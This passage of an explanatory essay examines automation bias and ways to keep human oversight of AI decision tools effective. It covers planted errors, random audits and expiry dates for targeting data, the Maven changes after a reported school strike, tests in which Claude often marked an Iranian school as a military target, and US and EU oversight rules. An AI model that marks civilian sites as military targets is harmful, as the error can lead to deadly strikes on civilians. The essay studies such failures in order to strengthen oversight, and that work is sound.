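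A later study, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), found a drawback to having people record a provisional answer before they see the AI's advice. Among its 19 veterinary radiologists, those who did this were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good advice from bad.

Judging first can raise the error rate. Suppose a machine errs on 10% of cases, and judging first raises the share of its errors that a reviewer overturns from 20% to 40%, and the share of its correct decisions that she overturns from 1% to 4%. By the review formula given earlier, the final error rate rises from 8.9% to 9.6%. If the machine erred on 30% of cases, the same changes would lower the final error rate from 24.7% to 20.8%.

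The main drawback of unaided readings is that they take longer, because the reviewer does the whole task herself. A hospital could require them for a random tenth of scans. That would keep doctors in practice for a tenth of the extra time, but it would protect only those scans from the software's influence.

### Confidence and explanations

An AI system can also report its confidence in each case, so that people can focus on checking the cases where it is less sure. Suppose it reports high confidence in 800 cases, of which 40 are wrong, and low confidence in 200, of which 60 are wrong. A reviewer who checks only the low-confidence cases checks 20% of the cases and sees 60% of the errors, but the 40 high-confidence errors go unchecked.

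Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that people adjusted their trust to the confidence an AI reported, but that this alone did not make their final decisions more accurate. They suggest that the person also needs knowledge the AI lacks. Reported confidence doesn't help if it comes from the same faulty record as the answer. For example, an outdated database entry can lead a program to report high confidence that a school is a barracks.

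*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people agree more with an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, a common result that limits how well explanations expose bad reasoning. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure and were right 73% of the time unaided. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With added images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used, the loss was 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

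An explanation is more useful when it makes the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the AI was hard to check without them. In the case of the Chinese ship, a link to the relevant line of the manifest would have let a reader find the mistake, while a paragraph on why the cargo was suspicious would probably have made the claim more persuasive.

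### Warnings

A warning is easy to add, but the evidence that it reduces errors is mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments with the same kind of invented tissue samples as in their earlier work. A supposed AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples and wrong advice on the other ten, which were all of one type. In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong or that 80% were correct, or they read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 online participants, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

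The table gives people's error rates on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | Message | With the AI | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | None | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | None | 30% | 28% |
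| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | None | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The same general warning cut errors by almost half in the second experiment but barely changed them in the third, while the AI was on. Even with a warning, people in the third experiment made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who had no AI.

In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the drop in errors from 24% without the warning to 15% with it suggests that the warning still helped once the AI was off, but the difference between these two groups was not significant. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning did help, because only the people who hadn't read it did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. Showing an effect of the warning would require a significant difference between the two groups that had used the AI.

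Warnings did little harm, since people still accepted most of the AI's correct advice. But warnings don't help people find the errors. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the AI's users said they had noticed mistakes, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Yet they followed about a third of its wrong recommendations.

### Planted errors

Airport X-ray screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. Security software therefore adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener whether she found them. This method, called threat image projection, gives her practice and feedback that the job would not otherwise provide.

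*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people in a laboratory search task missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A follow-up, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007), traced the extra misses to a shift in criterion, meaning that people could still tell targets from other objects but had become too ready to report that no target was there. Short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback reduced this bias when targets became rare again.

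Planted errors also let an organisation estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. Suppose a manager plants 20 errors in a batch of reports, and a reviewer finds eight of them along with six real errors. She caught 40% of the planted errors, so the batch probably contained about 15 real ones, of which she missed about nine.

The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of misread rules. Suppose a manager planted only swapped digits, but the real errors were 100 misread rules. At those rates, her staff would find 31 of the real errors, and she would assume they had caught 82% and conclude that there were about 38.

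Someone also has to remove every planted error before it reaches the permanent records. In target vetting, a test could include a hospital falsely labeled as a military target, but only if a separate safeguard prevented anyone from approving a strike on it.

### Audits of random cases

Reviewers who catch more errors still learn little about the cases that nobody examines. An organisation can learn about those by checking some at random. Suppose a program classifies 10,000 buildings and gets 800 wrong. Analysts check 500 that look odd and find 100 errors. A second team then checks 200 buildings chosen at random from the 10,000.

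| How the organisation estimates the error rate | Errors found | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-looking buildings, counting unchecked ones as correct | 100 | 1% of 10,000 |
| Odd-looking buildings, ignoring unchecked ones | 100 | 20% of 500 |
| Random audit | 16 on average | 8% of 200 |

If the random audit found 16 errors, the true rate would probably be between 5% and 13%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that 1% is wrong and that hundreds of misclassified buildings must look normal. The audit itself corrects few errors, but it is useful because the organisation learns that its ordinary checks are missing most of them.

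An audit of 200 cases is too small to show that a system is very accurate. Even if it finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

The auditors also need better evidence than the program used. The staff who checked Lavender's names may not have had any. In the building example, the second team would need recent images or information from people who know the area.

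Organizations can randomize some decisions as well as audits, provided that a wrong decision does limited harm. A bank could approve a few randomly chosen loans just below its cut-off, accept some losses and learn which of those borrowers repay. A police force could send a small share of patrols to random areas and use the data to correct for where police usually go. A hospital cannot withhold treatment at random, because patients could die.

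In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman used a large company's past recruitment records to test a program they built. It favoured applicants about whom it was uncertain, so that the company would learn about kinds of people it seldom interviewed. The applicants it chose were more likely to be hired than those chosen by the company's existing process, and were more diverse. These results rely on estimates of what would have happened to people the company never interviewed.

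### Labels made without the AI

People who label training data while looking at an AI's suggestions can pass the AI's bias on to its next version. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy et al., 2021) shows part of this process. In the study, 18 clinicians marked medical terms in patients' notes. When software had already filled in suggestions, the clinicians accepted some improper ones and added fewer labels of their own.

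Hiding the AI's suggestions from labelers lowers the loop gain. In the earlier example with a gain of 0.6, the bias settled at five points. If half of the labels came from people who never saw the suggestions, the gain would fall to 0.3 and the bias would settle at about 2.9 points. If all of the labels came from such people, the bias would be only the two points newly added each round.

Having people label data without seeing the AI's output assumes that the AI hasn't already influenced them. In experiments by Glickman and Sharot and by Vicente and Matute, people who had worked with a biased AI later made some of its errors on their own. The best labellers would therefore be people who don't normally use the system, but they are the hardest to find once everyone in a hospital has it. Paying them to label from scratch also costs more than paying someone to correct a draft. A developer with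 a small budget could use such labels for the test data first, so that at least the measured error rate is meaningful.

### Changing how reports carry claims

A source tag would record who or what first made a claim in a report, the date of the evidence behind it, and whether software reworded it. In the earlier example of the ship, the tags would show that all three copies came from one source, and a careful reader would keep their estimate at 9% instead of raising it to 91%. The tags would also let an AI system ignore its own past answers when it searches for evidence to support a claim.

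A tag that records a claim's origin has to stay with the claim, not just with the document. If each person who copies a claim keeps its tag 90% of the time, only 59% of claims still have one after five copies. A database could refuse untagged entries, but staff in a hurry might pick whatever source the form accepts. It may be safer to accept the entry, label its origin unknown and stop other software from counting it as independent.

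An organisation could also require an analyst to search for evidence against a claim before sending it out. If the search finds none, how much that supports the claim depends on how often such searches find contrary evidence for false claims and for true ones. If they find it for 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones, finding none multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.3, or three. If the rate is 10% for both, finding none leaves the odds unchanged, even if the analyst's report looks thorough.

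Evidence on a related technique, the "analysis of competing hypotheses", is discouraging. Analysts who use it list several explanations and look for evidence against each. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. It had mixed effects on the tendency to favour confirming evidence, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. The analysts trained to use it did not follow all of its steps. A single search for contrary evidence is simpler, so people may be more likely to do it properly, but that needs its own test.

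### Expiry dates

An expiry date would change a building's label from "military" to "unconfirmed" unless someone had rechecked it recently. The school in Minab kept its label for years after the evidence had changed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* describes satellite images that showed a playground and sports markings long before the attack. The Decoder reports that some of the target data the US military used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

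Suppose 1% of military buildings change to civilian use each year. If nobody rechecks a list of 1,000 military targets, about 20 of them (2%) will be civilian buildings after two years, and about 96 (almost 10%) after ten.

Rechecking every label on a list of 10,000 sites every two years would take 5,000 checks a year. At two hours each, that is 10,000 hours, or about six full-time analysts. That is a small number for a large military, but the work has to happen before a war, when nobody is waiting for the results. Software that gathers the evidence could shorten each check. However, The Decoder also reports that at least two US intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, and that the replacement for that database is years behind schedule.

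An expiry date that only produces a warning may achieve little, as the bypassed warnings before the Minab strike suggest. A stricter rule would take an expired target off the strike list until an analyst had looked at recent evidence, though this would sometimes delay an attack on a real base.

### The changes to Maven after Minab

On 22 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that US Central Command had changed how it chooses targets. According to the Russian outlet 72news, which relays the report, the command added open data sources to track where civilians are, made dozens of adjustments to Maven, and will use AI to check more data on what a building is used for. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* also describes tighter procedures and more use of AI to verify intelligence.

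Keating writes that Palantir upgraded the software to review the underlying intelligence again before it makes a recommendation. Fakti's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* says that the new tools look for inconsistencies and gaps that human reviewers missed. None of these accounts includes test results, and 72news reports that some defence officials and experts warned privately that the chances of another such strike were still high.

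An added check helps only where its errors differ from the first system's. Suppose a list contains 20 civilian buildings with old military labels. A check that mostly consults the same database might catch two of them, while one that consults local records might catch 12. Both could do equally well on other kinds of mistake, so an overall accuracy figure would not show which to buy.

On this reasoning, the open data is the most promising change. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Those listings were unrelated to the American database, so there was no reason to expect the same error in them. A listing may be missing or out of date, and an enemy could post a false one to protect a base. But a missing listing leaves the military no worse off than before, and a false one would lead to a delay and a closer look.

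The AI checks are harder to judge because their value depends on the data they use. A program that compares old and new images could reveal that a site has changed, but one that summarises the existing file will mostly repeat what is already there.

### Would an AI have recognised the school?

Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published trials in November 2026 that give some evidence on this question. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that the researchers used public satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separated the school from the military compound. They asked models to identify military targets by giving coordinates or drawing boxes, sometimes with a limit of three targets. They counted the school as a target if a box covered the building or a point fell inside the building's outline.

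Vals gave each model the request 32 times. When it asked plainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose the school in 22 trials (69%) and OpenAI's models never chose it, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg article. Models from Google, xAI and DeepSeek also sometimes marked civilian objects as military targets in Vals's tests.

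Claude usually made the same mistake as the human analysts, even though the wall was visible. This counts against the claim by Albergotti's sources that AI would be unlikely to make the Minab error. Adding Claude as a check on the analysts would not have helped much at this site.

Asking the same model again would not have helped either. If each answer independently had a 69% chance of including the school, a majority of five would include it about 82% of the time. Voting makes a model's most common answer look more certain, whether or not it is right.

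OpenAI's models never marked the school, but this doesn't show that a second company's model would have caught the mistake. They may have recognised the building as a school, or they may have held back from marking anything. To tell which, we would need to know how often they marked the real military buildings nearby. A check that objects to every target catches all of the errors, but it is useless because it also rejects every correct target.

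The models' task in the trials also differed from a checker's task. A model told to find military targets may treat every building as a candidate, while one asked whether a particular building is still military might detect the playground. The Maven checks are supposed to use more than satellite images. 32 answers about one school show how consistent a model is at that site, but not how often it would misjudge other sites.

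Vals called its study "a simplified experiment", NDTV reports. It left out legal review, human oversight and military doctrine, and its researchers had no access to the versions of these models made for governments. The results don't show that Claude contributed to the strike. Anthropic told reporters that such requests break its rules and that it was already preparing more safeguards. OpenAI said it was also developing more safeguards. A Pentagon official declined to comment on the study but said the department was committed to verifying intelligence rigorously.

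A more useful trial would give the existing human team and the proposed check several hundred sites whose current use is known, including many whose use had changed. It would measure what share of the team's errors the check catches and how many correct targets it wrongly questions. The Pentagon could run this trial without publishing the locations.

### What the rules require

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Such software can influence which targets a commander considers without falling under the directive, because a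 person formally makes the decision.

The proposals would make one named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI recommendations. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, which would require enough reviewers. The system would also keep a readable record of its reasoning, and logs that would make later audits possible. None of the proposals specifically requires anyone to find out whether past recommendations were right and tell the people choosing the next targets.

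Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a September hearing in Congress also questioned human approval, saying it may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. International talks have focused on weapons that act without a human operator, which leaves out software like Maven. The latest round, in Geneva, ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026).

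The EU's AI Act goes further for civilian systems. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 15 will address feedback loops directly by requiring developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

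The warning experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. Vicente and Matute add that current legislation doesn't specify what counts as adequate supervision or what skills overseers need. A hospital could satisfy a loose reading of Article 14 with a training session and an override button, even if its doctors caught very few errors. Measuring the share of errors doctors catch, through planted errors or random audits, would be a better test of compliance.

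The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A hospital's triage software may therefore have to meet oversight rules that don't apply to a program that nominates people for attack.

The Pentagon has principles for responsible AI, but it depends on staff to apply them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published a review on 14 October 2026. As of February, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

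The GAO also surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, which come from a 2021 memo rather than a binding instruction. Ten selected projects aren't enough to estimate a reliable rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. The most relevant finding for feedback loops is that three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, which is necessary to tell whether its errors are growing.

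The GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed to both. But officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while their office was being restructured. According to GAO, an earlier recommendation that the department set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce was still open in September 2025.
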